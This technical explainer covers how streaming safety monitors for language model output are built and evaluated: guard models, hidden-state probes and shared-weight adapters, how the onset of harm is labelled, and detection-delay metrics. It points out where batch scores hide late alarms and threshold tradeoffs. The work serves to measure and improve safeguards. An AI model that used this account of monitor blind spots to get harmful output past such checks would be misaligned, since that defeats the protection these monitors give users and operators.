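# Measuring how early streaming monitors stop harmful language model output, and how much leaks first

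## How a streaming monitor works and what a batch score leaves out

A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's response as the model writes it and can stop the response partway. Companies that serve language models use these monitors as a second safeguard, in case a user gets the model to answer a harmful request despite its training to refuse. When that happens, the text starts to appear on the user's screen, and how much of it the user can read depends on how soon the monitor stops the response.

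The usual way of testing a monitor ignores how much harmful output leaks before the monitor stops it. In batch evaluation, the tester gives the monitor a finished response and compares its single score with a single label, harmful or harmless. Most safety benchmarks have no finer labels. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) argues that one label per response cannot show when the harmful content first appeared, or whether a monitor reacted to it promptly.

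### Tokens and the screen

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. English text averages about four tokens for every three words. To write a response, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end. Some by-products of this process are useful for monitoring. Each layer of the network produces a hidden state for the current token, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The model also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step.

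Chat services usually send tokens to the user as the model produces them, but some classifiers need a complete response. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator must then either hold the response until the check finishes, which makes the user wait, or display the text unchecked and accept an exposure window in which harmful content may already be on the screen. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the check on a complete response "full detection". Its alternative is "partial detection", in which the monitor judges an unfinished response and can end it. An operator can still log a late verdict or use it to suspend an account, but as *PGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, notes, it cannot prevent harm from content that users have already seen.

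### Three kinds of monitor

The most self-contained design is a guard model, a second language model that reads what the first one writes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how one built by the Qwen team works. The user's prompt goes to the chat model and the guard at the same time, and the guard labels it. If the conversation goes ahead, the software forwards each output token to the guard immediately, and the guard labels it safe, unsafe or controversial.

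Many guard models write their verdict as text, which works badly for streaming because the guard would have to write a new verdict after every token of the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the written label with a linear layer on the final hidden state of a 0.8-billion-parameter model. This type of model reads from left to right, so its state at token t depends only on the prompt and the first t tokens of the response. One pass over the response therefore yields a verdict for every prefix, meaning the first t tokens for each value of t.

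A probe does not need a second model. It is a small classifier that turns the hidden states the generator has already computed into a risk score. In the simplest case the score is σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for passing the same token through a separate 4-billion-parameter guard. The probe does not need its own forward pass either. In *PGuard*, the pass that predicts the next token also supplies the hidden states for scoring the current one. The drawback is that a probe needs access to the generator's internals and works with only one particular model, while a guard that reads text can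 monitor any model.

The third design is an adapter that shares the generator's weights. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents one called ToRA. The generator and the monitor run through the lower layers together. In the upper half, the monitor branches off and adds small learned corrections to the generator's frozen weights. Where the generator computes Wx, the monitor computes Wx + sB(Ax), where A and B are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. The branch reads the generator's cached keys and values instead of keeping its own, and it ends in a classifier instead of a next-token prediction. The chip loads each shared weight once and uses it for both computations. Nothing flows back from the branch to the generator, so the monitor does not change the generator's predictions.

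Zibakhsh and colleagues ran one monitor of each kind beside the same 0.6-billion-parameter generator, on one graphics card:

| Kind of monitor | What it reads | Added time per token | Tokens per second (336 with no monitor) | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | the text | 85.9% | 181 | about 2,050 MiB |
| Probe (SingProbe) | the generator's hidden states | 1.6% | 331 | about 6 MiB |
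| Adapter (ToRA) | the generator's states and cache, through adapted layers | 3.5% | 325 | about 9 MiB |

The times are for a context of about 2,000 tokens and the memory for about 8,000. The guard's figure is worse than it would be in many deployments because the guard is as large as the model it monitors. With a generator a hundred times its size, it would add proportionally far less. The test conditions also favour the adapter, because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity when it handles one conversation at a time. Zibakhsh and colleagues concede that the advantage may shrink when a server handles many conversations at once.

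Operators can also combine different kinds of monitor. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange. When the score crosses a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier and bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month of production use, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

### One response through the loop

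Streaming monitors all run in much the same loop, whatever they are made of. For example, a response might run to 200 tokens if nothing stopped it. The first 20 tokens are harmless, perhaps a polite opening and a restatement of the question. The harmful instructions start at token 21 and continue to the end. The operator has set the monitor's threshold to 0.75.

The generator writes token 1. The monitor computes a score near zero from the prompt and that token. The alarm rule, which turns scores into a decision to stop, compares the score with 0.75 and returns "continue", so the generator writes token 2. This repeats through token 23. Tokens 21, 22 and 23 are already harmful, but the score is still near zero. At token 24 it jumps to 0.95, the rule returns "halt", and the software stops the generator before it writes tokens 25 to 200.

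*FreoStream* (2026) formally defines the loop as a monitor that, at each step t, uses the prompt, the earlier tokens and token t to produce a pair (r, a), where r is a judgement (safe or unsafe) and a is an action (continue or block). The simplest rule is to block when a single score is at or above a threshold, though some monitors wait for two unsafe tokens in a row or use a running count. *PGuard* instead passes its scores to the application, which may report the content, interrupt the response or steer it elsewhere. In this report, an alarm always halts the response.

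The monitor has to decide without knowing how the response will continue, and developers disagree about what its score should mean. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a partial response that reads "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor that looks for harm in the text so far may score this as safe, since no instruction has appeared yet. Their monitor estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, and would give the same text a high score.

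Cunningham and colleagues write that a single flag blocks all subsequent content. The monitor therefore has 200 chances to mistakenly cut off a harmless response of 200 tokens.

### The batch measures

A tester who grades a monitor on finished responses has to reduce each response's token scores to one verdict. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two ways of doing this. One takes the verdict at the last token, and the other counts a response as flagged if any token triggers the monitor. *NExT-Guard* (2026) also uses the any-token method for the streaming monitors it compares. This method is closer to how a monitor works in deployment. If a score spikes in the middle of a harmless response and then subsides, the last-token verdict is "safe", although a live monitor would have stopped the response at the spike.

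With a single threshold, at least one token triggers the monitor exactly when the highest score in the response reaches the threshold. The any-token verdict therefore depends only on the maximum score, M = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T), where s_t is the score at token t and T is the response's length in tokens.

Once each response has a verdict, three measures follow from simple counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags.
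- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Li, Wu and colleagues choose F1 because a practical monitor must catch harmful content while blocking few benign requests. Li, Sheng and colleagues compute F1 separately for harmful and harmless responses, then average the two scores to get macro F1. All of these figures depend on the threshold. Precision also depends on the share of harmful responses in the test set. If half are harmful, precision will be higher than on ordinary traffic, where harmless responses vastly outnumber harmful ones.

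The response-level AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. To compute it, the tester pairs every harmful response with every harmless one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful response scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

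A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful response above every harmless one gets 1.

When a response's score is its maximum token score M, the AUROC does not depend on the order of the token scores. Shuffling the 200 token scores of a response leaves M unchanged, so every pairwise comparison and the AUROC stay the same. A peak at the first harmful token therefore counts as much as a peak at the last, or a peak at token 5 of the response above, before anything harmful has appeared. Recall, precision and F1 under the any-token rule don't measure timing either, because they depend only on which maxima reach the threshold.

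### Two monitors with one score

An invented example illustrates this gap. Monitors A and B each score eight responses, four of which are harmful. Like the response in the loop above, each harmful response is 200 tokens long and harmful from token 21 to the end, so it contains 180 harmful tokens. On each harmful response, both monitors' scores start near zero and then jump to the same maximum, but they jump at different times.

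| Harmful response | Highest score (A and B) | A jumps at | B jumps at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4th harmful token (token 24) | 40th harmful token (token 60) |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6th harmful token (token 26) | 60th harmful token (token 80) |
| 3 | 0.80 | 8th harmful token (token 28) | 80th harmful token (token 100) |
| 4 | 0.60 | 10th harmful token (token 30) | 100th harmful token (token 120) |

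The other four responses are harmless, and on these both monitors reach highest scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

Four harmful and four harmless responses make 16 pairs. Harmful responses 1, 2 and 3 score higher than all four harmless ones, which accounts for 12 pairs. Response 4, at 0.60, scores higher than the harmless responses at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 but lower than the one at 0.70, which adds 3 more. So the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94, for both A and B. At a threshold of 0.75, each monitor catches three of the four harmful responses and raises no false alarms, so recall is 0.75, precision is 1 and F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86. A and B flag exactly the same responses at every threshold, so any measure that counts flagged responses is the same for both.

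Real monitors will seldom tie this neatly, but it is easy to build one like B by accident. Zibakhsh and colleagues warn that training only on final-token labels may produce a monitor that classifies completed responses accurately but fails to detect harmful content early. Li, Wu and colleagues similarly argue that such training teaches the monitor to be correct only at the end, which encourages late alarms. A developer who then checks the monitor with a batch score won't see the problem. Some developers record the timing separately. For example, a table of individual cases in *ADTGuard* (2026) has separate columns for the maximum risk, the first alarm and the tokens released.

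The batch score does not show when the alarm came. On harmful response 1, A raised it at token 24 and B at token 60, and each counts as one catch. The score also leaves out how much the user could read before the output was stopped. That depends on the alarm's position and on whether the service holds tokens back while the monitor works, and a measure of it must also cover cases such as response 4, where no alarm comes at this threshold. Finally, the score does not show how often either monitor would stop a harmless conversation. Neither flags any of the four harmless responses at 0.75, but a conversation contains many responses, and an alarm on any one of them interrupts it.

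## Deciding where harm begins in a response

In the example above, monitor A raised its alarm at the 4th harmful token of one response and monitor B at the 40th. Both counts start from token 21, the first harmful token. Real responses don't come with this position marked, so a person or a model has to read each one and decide where the harm begins. This position is called the harm onset. It is the first harmful token, or the first harmful sentence if the labels only mark sentences. Testers measure every delay from the onset, so an error in the onset label causes an error in the delay.

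### Four ways to label an onset

The most direct method is to have people mark the harmful tokens. To study when monitors trigger, *NExT-Guard* had annotators mark the tokens with explicit harmful content in 300 responses and took the first marked token as the onset of harm.

Marking the exact token where harm begins gives the finest labels, but people often disagree about individual tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites "low inter-annotator agreement" as a reason to mark sentences instead. For their test set, the Qwen team split each response into sentences and asked annotators for the first one where the content becomes unsafe or controversial. They label content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the context or on an application's rules. They dropped responses with inconsistent annotations.

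Li, Sheng and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm using a language model, which can label far more text than people can. The model split each response into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labeled individual words with a grammatical rule that counts every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful, and every other word as harmless. They had first tried two ways of finding the harmful words directly. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the tokens to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response became harmless, and marked the deleted words. The researchers checked the results by hand and found neither method acceptable.

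The labelling model can also be another streaming monitor. *FreoStream* runs Qwen3Guard-Stream over each response, keeps the responses it flags, and records the token where each flag occurs. *FreoStream* uses these labels for training, and they are an easy way to make training data. Using them as test labels would be circular, because Qwen3Guard-Stream would get a perfect score against its own alarms and any response it missed would never enter the test.

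The fourth method uses sampled continuations. To label their training data, the Qwen team take a response they know is unsafe or controversial and cut it off after each token. Several language models continue each prefix in several ways, and a guard model judges every completed response. A prefix passes this first test if at least 85% of its completions are judged unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

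This test flags some prefixes too early, since language models can drift into harmful content from a harmless opening. A second model therefore judges whether the prefix alone is unsafe. The onset is the first token at which both tests classify the prefix as unsafe. The *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that this procedure takes too much computation. With 20 continuations per prefix, a 200-token response would need 4,000 completions and as many judgements.

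### The main labelled sets

The datasets with onset labels differ in size, how fine the labels are and the type of response they contain. StreamSafe, in the third row below, comes from *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that checks a response one sentence at a time.

| Set | Size | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3GuardTest, the part named response_loc | 813 harmful responses | the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence |
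| FineHarm | about 29,000 prompts with responses, of which 12,837 responses are harmful | harmful words |
| StreamSafe | 62,000 full and partial conversations | whether the text up to the end of a given sentence is safe, uncertain or unsafe |
| *NExT-Guard*'s timing set | 300 responses | tokens with explicit harmful content |

The Qwen team drew the responses in response_loc at random from public safety benchmarks and their own data. They also labelled 569 responses that include the model's reasoning before its answer, and found detection much harder in these because the reasoning is informal and loosely structured. The 813 responses without reasoning are all harmful, so testing a monitor on them measures when it fires but not how often it fires on harmless text.

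FineHarm is much larger. Li, Sheng and colleagues took responses from an existing dataset, WildGuard, and generated additional harmful ones with an uncensored model. Three moderation services voted on the new responses. After a model labelled each sentence, the team kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. The number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter accounts for the whole loss, the labelling model marked at least one sentence as harmful in 45% of the responses that already had a benign label. This may be because it was instructed to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". A model that marks merely sensitive sentences will often put the onset of harm too early. The filter also removes borderline harmless responses, on which a monitor is most likely to raise a false alarm.

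To justify the grammar rule, Li, Sheng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on labels from each of the three methods. It reached a macro F1 of 97.9 with the grammar rule, 92.8 with the deleted words and 89.9 with the probability differences. But these are batch scores, so a rule that marked the wrong words in the right responses might do nearly as well. Li, Sheng and colleagues also concede that the rule may miss semantic and pragmatic factors that make a response harmful. The *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises the labels as heuristic and introduces a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to test whether a monitor stays silent through a benign opening and then reacts promptly to harm.

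The size of StreamSafe is hard to compare with the others because its 62,000 examples include many shortened copies of the same conversations. Yu and colleagues collected safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful queries and added conversations from a public dataset, Aegis 2.0. They cut the answers at punctuation marks and stored the text up to a chosen sentence as a separate example. In unsafe answers they made more cuts around the first unsafe sentence, where a monitor most needs training examples. Testers must also choose whether to count text labelled "uncertain" as harmful, which can make the onset earlier by a sentence or more.

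### What a sentence label hides

The instructions for labelling FineHarm include an example of a harmful sentence: "Here are the detailed steps on how to physically harm a public figure". Suppose that a monitor fires at the word "harm", the tenth of the thirteen words. Its delay depends on the convention:

- Counted from the start of the sentence, the delay is 10 words.
- Under the grammar rule, the onset is at "detailed", or at "are" if the software counts it as a verb. The delay is 7 or 9 words.
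- An annotator who looks for explicit harm might mark "harm" itself, which makes the delay 1 word, the best possible.
- Counted from the end of the sentence, the alarm comes 3 words early.

Someone could also argue that the sentence only announces the harm, which begins with the first actual step.

Kavumba and colleagues faced this problem when testing their monitor, StreamGuard, on response_loc. They point out that a marked sentence typically opens with neutral words, so its first token is a poor stand-in for the onset of harm. They therefore use the sentence's last token as the cutoff. An alarm at or before that token is on time, an alarm after it is late, and a response with no alarm is a miss. This rule does not penalize a monitor for waiting for the harmful words, but it gives full credit to any earlier alarm, including one at the first token of the response.

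According to a footnote in the same paper, the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 responses. Only about 73 responses have a complete harmless sentence before the harm, so the set hardly tests whether a monitor can avoid flagging a harmless opening.

A monitor that always fires at the first token, regardless of the text, would be on time in all 813 responses. No monitor that Kavumba and colleagues tested did as well, and their main 8-billion-parameter version was on time in 92.6%. The always-firing monitor would also score 91% on the Qwen team's measure, which is the share of responses in which the first flagged token falls inside the marked sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores nearly 86.0%. Only tests on harmless responses can reveal that such a monitor is useless, which is why Kavumba and colleagues also report false alarms on a separate set.

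Harm begins later in some sets. Yu and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on several benchmarks. Within the first sentence, it flagged 77% of unsafe responses in Safe-RLHF, a benchmark of single answers, but 26% in StreamSafe, where the model reasons before it answers. Alarms only roughly indicate where harm begins, but a gap this wide suggests that harm tends to start later in StreamSafe. FineHarm also contains responses with long harmless stretches. In one, the user asks for four things, and the model sorts numbers, writes a poem about the ocean, explains how to break into someone's email, and then gives a recipe for an omelette. Harmful responses to harmful prompts in FineHarm average 21 sentences, and fewer than half of all the sentences in these responses are harmful. Such responses are a better test of timing, provided that the labels are right.

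### Explicit harm and likely harm

Better labels wouldn't settle every case, because developers disagree about what an onset is. The human annotators at Qwen and *NExT-Guard* looked for text that is already harmful. StreamGuard, as described earlier, scores likely continuations instead. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, Kavumba and colleagues train it towards the target

V(t) = the expected value of O(x, first t tokens + continuation),

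where O is a safety judge that scores a completed response from 0 to 1, and the expectation runs over the ways in which the response might continue. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimate it by sampling M continuations and averaging the judge's scores:

v(t) = (1/M) × [O₁ + O₂ + … + O_M].

The main setup uses 16 continuations per prefix (M = 16), four from each of four language models. If the judge gives 12 of the completed responses a score of 1 and the other 4 a score of 0, the target for that prefix is 0.75. At the last token the response is already complete, so the target is the response's own label.

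The Qwen team also sample continuations, but they add the second judge to remove risk that has not yet appeared in the text. Kavumba and colleagues want to keep that risk. Their target might rise gradually from 0.1 to 0.9 over a dozen tokens, in which case the point at which the monitor fires depends on the threshold the operator picks. The target can also be low for a response that turned harmful, if most continuations of the prefix were harmless, or high for a response that ended in a refusal, if most were harmful.

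The argument for forecasting is practical. If the service shows each token immediately, a monitor that waits for the first harmful token lets that token through, so only an earlier alarm can keep the leak at zero. Responses often give some warning. Li, Sheng and colleagues describe one that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and offers a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. The harm is in the guide, but "However" is the first sign of it. Their monitor detects such words, which they consider a strength.

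Explicit harm, however, is something people can check. If a monitor stops a response after an innocent sentence, nobody can tell from the transcript whether the next sentence would have been dangerous. An onset based on likely harm also depends on which models write the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against models that treat every generic opening as dangerous, as well as models that refuse so often that they hide the risk. In their experiments, the finished monitor was on time in 93.8% of responses when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, but in only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did, although the text and the human labels were the same. The models that write the continuations may also behave quite differently from the model that the operator wants to monitor.

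Explicit harm seems the better starting point for measuring delay, mainly because two people can look at the same text and argue about it. An alarm before that point may correctly anticipate harm or stop the response prematurely, and the onset label alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Monitors that fire before the onset

The most direct evidence on early alarms is the timing study in *NExT-Guard*. It compares the 300 human-marked onsets with the points at which three monitors first fired: *NExT-Guard*'s own, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, and SCM-7B, the largest monitor from Li, Sheng and colleagues. The last two were trained on token labels, and *NExT-Guard*'s needs none. Both token-trained monitors fired near the start of the response far more often than people marked an onset there, while *NExT-Guard*'s alarms followed the human onsets closely.

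*NExT-Guard* attributes the early alarms to overfitting, in which a monitor learns to react to individual keywords regardless of context. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard-Stream, because its training labels mark a token as unsafe only once a judge has found the text already unsafe. But those labels also cover controversial content, and a monitor that reacts to such content will raise an alarm before an annotator looking for explicit harm marks the text as harmful. The explanation is weaker for SCM-7B, because Li, Sheng and colleagues trained it to take possible future text into account, so some of its early alarms may be intentional.

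The comparison can't show whether an early alarm correctly predicts harm or is premature, because all 300 responses contain harm that is easy to locate, so an early alarm always precedes real harm. To tell the two apart, a tester would also need responses that open in a similar way but stay harmless. The tester could instead have the generator continue many times from the point of each alarm and count how often harm follows.

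The monitors also ran with their default settings. Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it fire earlier or at the same point on every response, so some of the difference may come from the settings. A fair comparison would first adjust the monitors until they raised the same number of false alarms.

The way *NExT-Guard* presents the positions also hides how early or late individual alarms are. It divides each position by the length of the response, so an alarm that comes 5% too early is 2 tokens early in a response of 40 tokens and 40 tokens early in one of 800. It also compares the overall distributions of alarm positions and harm positions, instead of comparing the two positions within each response. Suppose harm begins 10% of the way into one response and 60% into another, and a monitor fires at 60% in the first and 10% in the second. The first alarm is very late and the second very early,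 but the two distributions match perfectly.

*NExT-Guard*'s result is compatible with the Qwen team's figure of nearly 86.0%. In the Qwen data, the marked sentence is nearly always the first one, and an alarm at its second word counts as a hit. The same alarm would count as early under a token label placed later in the sentence.

### How far a wrong onset moves the delay

There is little published evidence on how well annotators agree. The Qwen team describes agreement on tokens as low but gives no figure, and does not report how many responses it dropped for inconsistent sentence labels. *NExT-Guard* does not report how many annotators labeled each response or how often they agreed. Dropping disputed responses probably also makes a test set easier, because people are more likely to agree about a response that is harmful from its first sentence than about one that turns harmful gradually.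 This may partly explain the 91%.

Without agreement figures, a tester can at best work out how much a labelling error would matter. If the onset is at token o and the alarm at token a, the delay is a − o + 1, counting both ends. Labelling the onset 5 tokens too early therefore adds 5 to the delay, and 5 tokens too late subtracts 5. The table shows these effects for monitors A and B from the earlier example, using the three harmful responses that both catch at a threshold of 0.75.

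| Labelled onset | Mean delay of A | Mean delay of B | B minus A | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 16 (5 too early) | 11 | 65 | 54 | 5.9 |
| Token 21 (correct) | 6 | 60 | 54 | 10 |
| Token 26 (5 too late) | 1 | 55 | 54 | 55 |

An error of 5 tokens in the onset hardly changes B's mean delay, but it nearly doubles A's or reduces it almost to zero. Claims that one monitor is "ten times faster" than another are especially unreliable, since the same error can turn a factor of 10 into 6 or 55. The difference between the two means stays at 54 because the onset cancels in the subtraction. When two monitors are compared on the same responses, the difference between their alarm positions is therefore much more reliable than the ratio of their delays.

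Sentence labels can produce errors much larger than 5 tokens. In FineHarm, the harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 20 words per sentence, or roughly 26 tokens. If the first explicitly harmful token is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sentence, counting from the start makes the average delay about 13 tokens too long, and counting from the end makes it about 13 too short. An error of 13 tokens is more than twice A's true mean delay. Labelling more responses would not remove this shift. With 813 responses, the random part of the error averages out to about a quarter of a token, but the 13-token shift remains.

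Tokenization is another source of error. Different models split the same text differently, so token 21 for one monitor may be token 19 for another. Kavumba and colleagues feed every monitor the text in steps set by the Qwen tokenizer, so that all positions are on one scale.

Alarms before the labelled onset need separate treatment. With the onset at token 26, A's alarm at token 24 has a delay of −1. A tester who rounds this up to zero, or drops the response, changes A's mean but not B's, so the difference between them is no longer 54. Keeping the negative value preserves the difference, but early alarms can then offset late ones in the average. Reporting the share of alarms that come before the onset, along with the delays of the other alarms, is clearer.

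## Counting tokens to detection

With the onset at position o and the first "halt" from the alarm rule at position a, the detection delay is, as before,

D = a − o + 1.

A monitor that fires on the first harmful token has a delay of 1, and one that fires before the onset has a delay of zero or less. If the monitor never fires, there is no alarm position a, so the delay is undefined.

Monitors A and B from the earlier example have identical batch scores, and both miss response 4 at a threshold of 0.75. On the three harmful responses they detect, A's delays are 4, 6 and 8 tokens and B's are 40, 60 and 80, so the median delay among detected responses is 6 tokens for A and 60 for B.

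Real monitors can differ in much the same way. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a pilot version of ToRA without the onset labels used for the final version. With both versions set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation responses, the pilot caught 85.0% of harmful responses and the final version 83.6%. The pilot's median delay was 25 tokens, compared with 5 for the final version. The pilot was a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

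### Where each measure starts counting

Other papers time their monitors with relatives of this delay, and several of these count from the start of the response.

| Measure | Counts from | Unit | What happens to a miss | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay among detected responses | harm onset | tokens | left out | Zibakhsh and colleagues |
| Detection within the first K sentences | start of the response | sentences | counts as a failure | Yu and colleagues |
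| Mean first detection sentence | start of the response | sentences | left out | Yu and colleagues |
| Share of the response read before the alarm | start of the response | % of tokens | left out, or counts as 100% | Yu and colleagues; Li, Sheng and colleagues |
| Exact hit | no starting point: the alarm must fall inside the harmful span | yes or no | counts as a failure | Zibakhsh and colleagues |
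| On time, late or miss | end of the marked sentence | three categories | has its own category | Kavumba and colleagues |

To define the two sentence measures, let f be the number of the sentence at which the monitor first flags a harmful response, with f = ∞ if it never does. Then

Detection@K = (harmful responses with f ≤ K) / (all harmful responses),

and the mean first detection sentence is the average of f over the responses where f is finite. Neither formula contains the onset. If harm begins in the fifth sentence and the monitor flags that sentence, it has reacted as fast as a sentence-level monitor can, but the response still counts as a failure in Detection@4. A monitor that flags the harmless first sentence gets the best possible score. When two monitors run on the same responses, the difference in f still shows which one fired earlier, though it can't show whether the earlier alarm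 was premature.

A "sentence" can also be shorter than a grammatical sentence. Yu and colleagues split responses at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, even inside decimal numbers and web addresses. Their chunks average about 10 tokens, so detection within two "sentences" means detection within roughly 20 tokens, which is less than one average sentence in FineHarm.

The share of the response read before the alarm has a different problem, because it depends on how long the response would have been. For the monitor in *SentGuard*, this share is 27% on the BeaverTails benchmark and 5% on another, WildGuardTest. Stopping early saves an average of 64 tokens on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest. If the shares are ratios of these averages, the monitor read about 23 tokens before firing on BeaverTails and about 22 on WildGuardTest. In that case, it was about equally quick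 on both, and the shares differ because the harmful responses in WildGuardTest are longer.

An exact hit requires the first flag to fall inside the sentence marked as harmful, so early and late alarms both count as misses. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured exact hits on the 813 harmful responses of response_loc, with thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless validation responses. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 61.0% of the harmful responses but had exact hits on only 43.3%, so its first flag fell outside the marked sentence in 17.7%. The marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of the 813 responses, so an early alarm was possible in at most 9%. At least about half of the alarms outside the marked sentence must therefore have been late.

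### The first 18% of tokens

The best-known timing result comes from Li, Sheng and colleagues, who report that their streaming content monitor reaches a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing only the first 18% of tokens on average. The 18% is the average position in harmful responses at which the monitor raised its alarm. About half of the alarms came within the first 10% of tokens, and over 80% came within the first 30%.

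This is a position in the response, so it does not measure how quickly the monitor reacted to harm. Harmful responses to harmful prompts in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. If the harm started at the first word, the user could have read 75 words of it, but if it started at the 70th, the monitor reacted almost immediately. An alarm at 18% can also come too soon, as in the four-part FineHarm response described earlier, where it would interrupt the poem. With FineHarm's word labels, a tester could instead count from where the harm starts.

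The monitor reads a harmful response until it fires and a harmless one to the end, so the claim does not mean that it could stop after 18% of each response and still reach 0.95. If it stopped there, it would catch at least half of the harmful responses but probably not much more than 80%. The largest version catches 97.2% when it can read to the end.

Misses are too few to make much difference here. If the 18% covers only detected responses, counting each miss as 100% would raise the average to about 20%. The figure is useful for measuring how much generation an early stop saves, which is about four fifths of a typical harmful response.

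### Why misses can't be left out

When a monitor misses many responses, leaving them out of the average can reward it for failing. Suppose that an operator changes monitor A's threshold in the earlier example:

| A's threshold | Harmful responses caught | Median delay among those caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 7 tokens |
| 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 6 tokens |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 5 tokens |
| 0.92 | 1 of 4 | 4 tokens |

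Each increase in the threshold makes A miss another response but shortens its median delay, because the responses A scores highest are also the ones it catches soonest. As the threshold rises, the slow catches become misses and drop out of the median.

With real monitors, raising the threshold also has the opposite effect of lengthening the delay, because a score that climbs gradually takes longer to reach it. When Zibakhsh and colleagues tightened the limit on flagged harmless responses from 5% to 1%, the median delay rose from 7 tokens to 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and from 7 to 12 for SingProbe. SingProbe's lower median at 1% doesn't show that it is faster, because it caught 48.5% of the harmful responses, against 61.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the ones it missed may be the ones that Qwen3Guard-Stream caught late. SingProbe's median must exclude misses, since it missed more than half of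 the harmful responses and a median over all of them would fall on a miss.

In the 5% results, both monitors have a median delay of 7 tokens, but Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped noticeably more harmful responses within 7 tokens of the onset. By then, each monitor had caught about half of the responses it detected at all. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, that is half of 84.7%, or about 42% of all harmful responses, compared with half of 71.8%, or about 36%, for SingProbe.

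### Four ways to count a miss

One remedy is to assign each miss a delay of T − o + 1, where T is the last token of the response, as though the alarm had come at that token. In the example this is 180 tokens. A's mean delay becomes (4 + 6 + 8 + 180) / 4 = 49.5 tokens and B's becomes 90. Raising A's threshold to 0.92 no longer helps, because three misses raise the mean to 136. The weakness is that the assigned delay depends on the length of the responses in the test set. Missing a harmful answer of 30 tokens adds a delay of only 30, which is shorter than B's fastest catch.

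Capping the delay removes this dependence on length. The tester picks a cap C and counts misses and any longer delays as C. With C = 50, the mean is (4 + 6 + 8 + 50) / 4 = 17 tokens for A and (40 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 47.5 for B. A cap makes sense if most of the damage is done once the user has received a certain amount of text, such as a complete set of instructions. But that amount varies with the type of harm, and the choice of C affects the result. With C = 100, the means are 29.5 for A and 70 for B.

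The tester can also avoid averaging altogether and report recall at fixed delays:

R(d) = (harmful responses with an alarm within d tokens of the onset) / (all harmful responses).

This is Detection@K measured in tokens from the onset. A miss stays in the denominator at every d, so there is no need to assign it a token count.

| Measure at a threshold of 0.75 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay, misses left out | 6 tokens | 60 tokens |
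| Mean delay, misses charged the remaining length | 49.5 tokens | 90 tokens |
| Mean delay, capped at 50 | 17 tokens | 47.5 tokens |
| Recall within 10 tokens | 75% | 0% |
| Recall within 50 tokens | 75% | 25% |
| Recall within 100 tokens | 75% | 75% |

The last three rows are the most informative, showing that A and B eventually catch the same share of harmful responses but A catches them much sooner. The means combine the share caught with the speed of detection. In the row that counts the remaining length for a miss, the miss that A and B share accounts for 180 of A's 198 tokens, so B looks less than twice as slow as A even though each of its catches took ten times as long.

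A survival curve extends this idea to every possible delay. Statisticians developed survival curves for studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so that their time of death is unknown. For a monitor, the "death" is the alarm. Let n_d be the number of harmful responses that reach their d-th harmful token without an earlier alarm, and e_d the number in which the alarm comes at that token. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still without an alarm after d tokens is

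S(d) = (1 − e₁/n₁) × (1 − e₂/n₂) × … × (1 − e_d/n_d).

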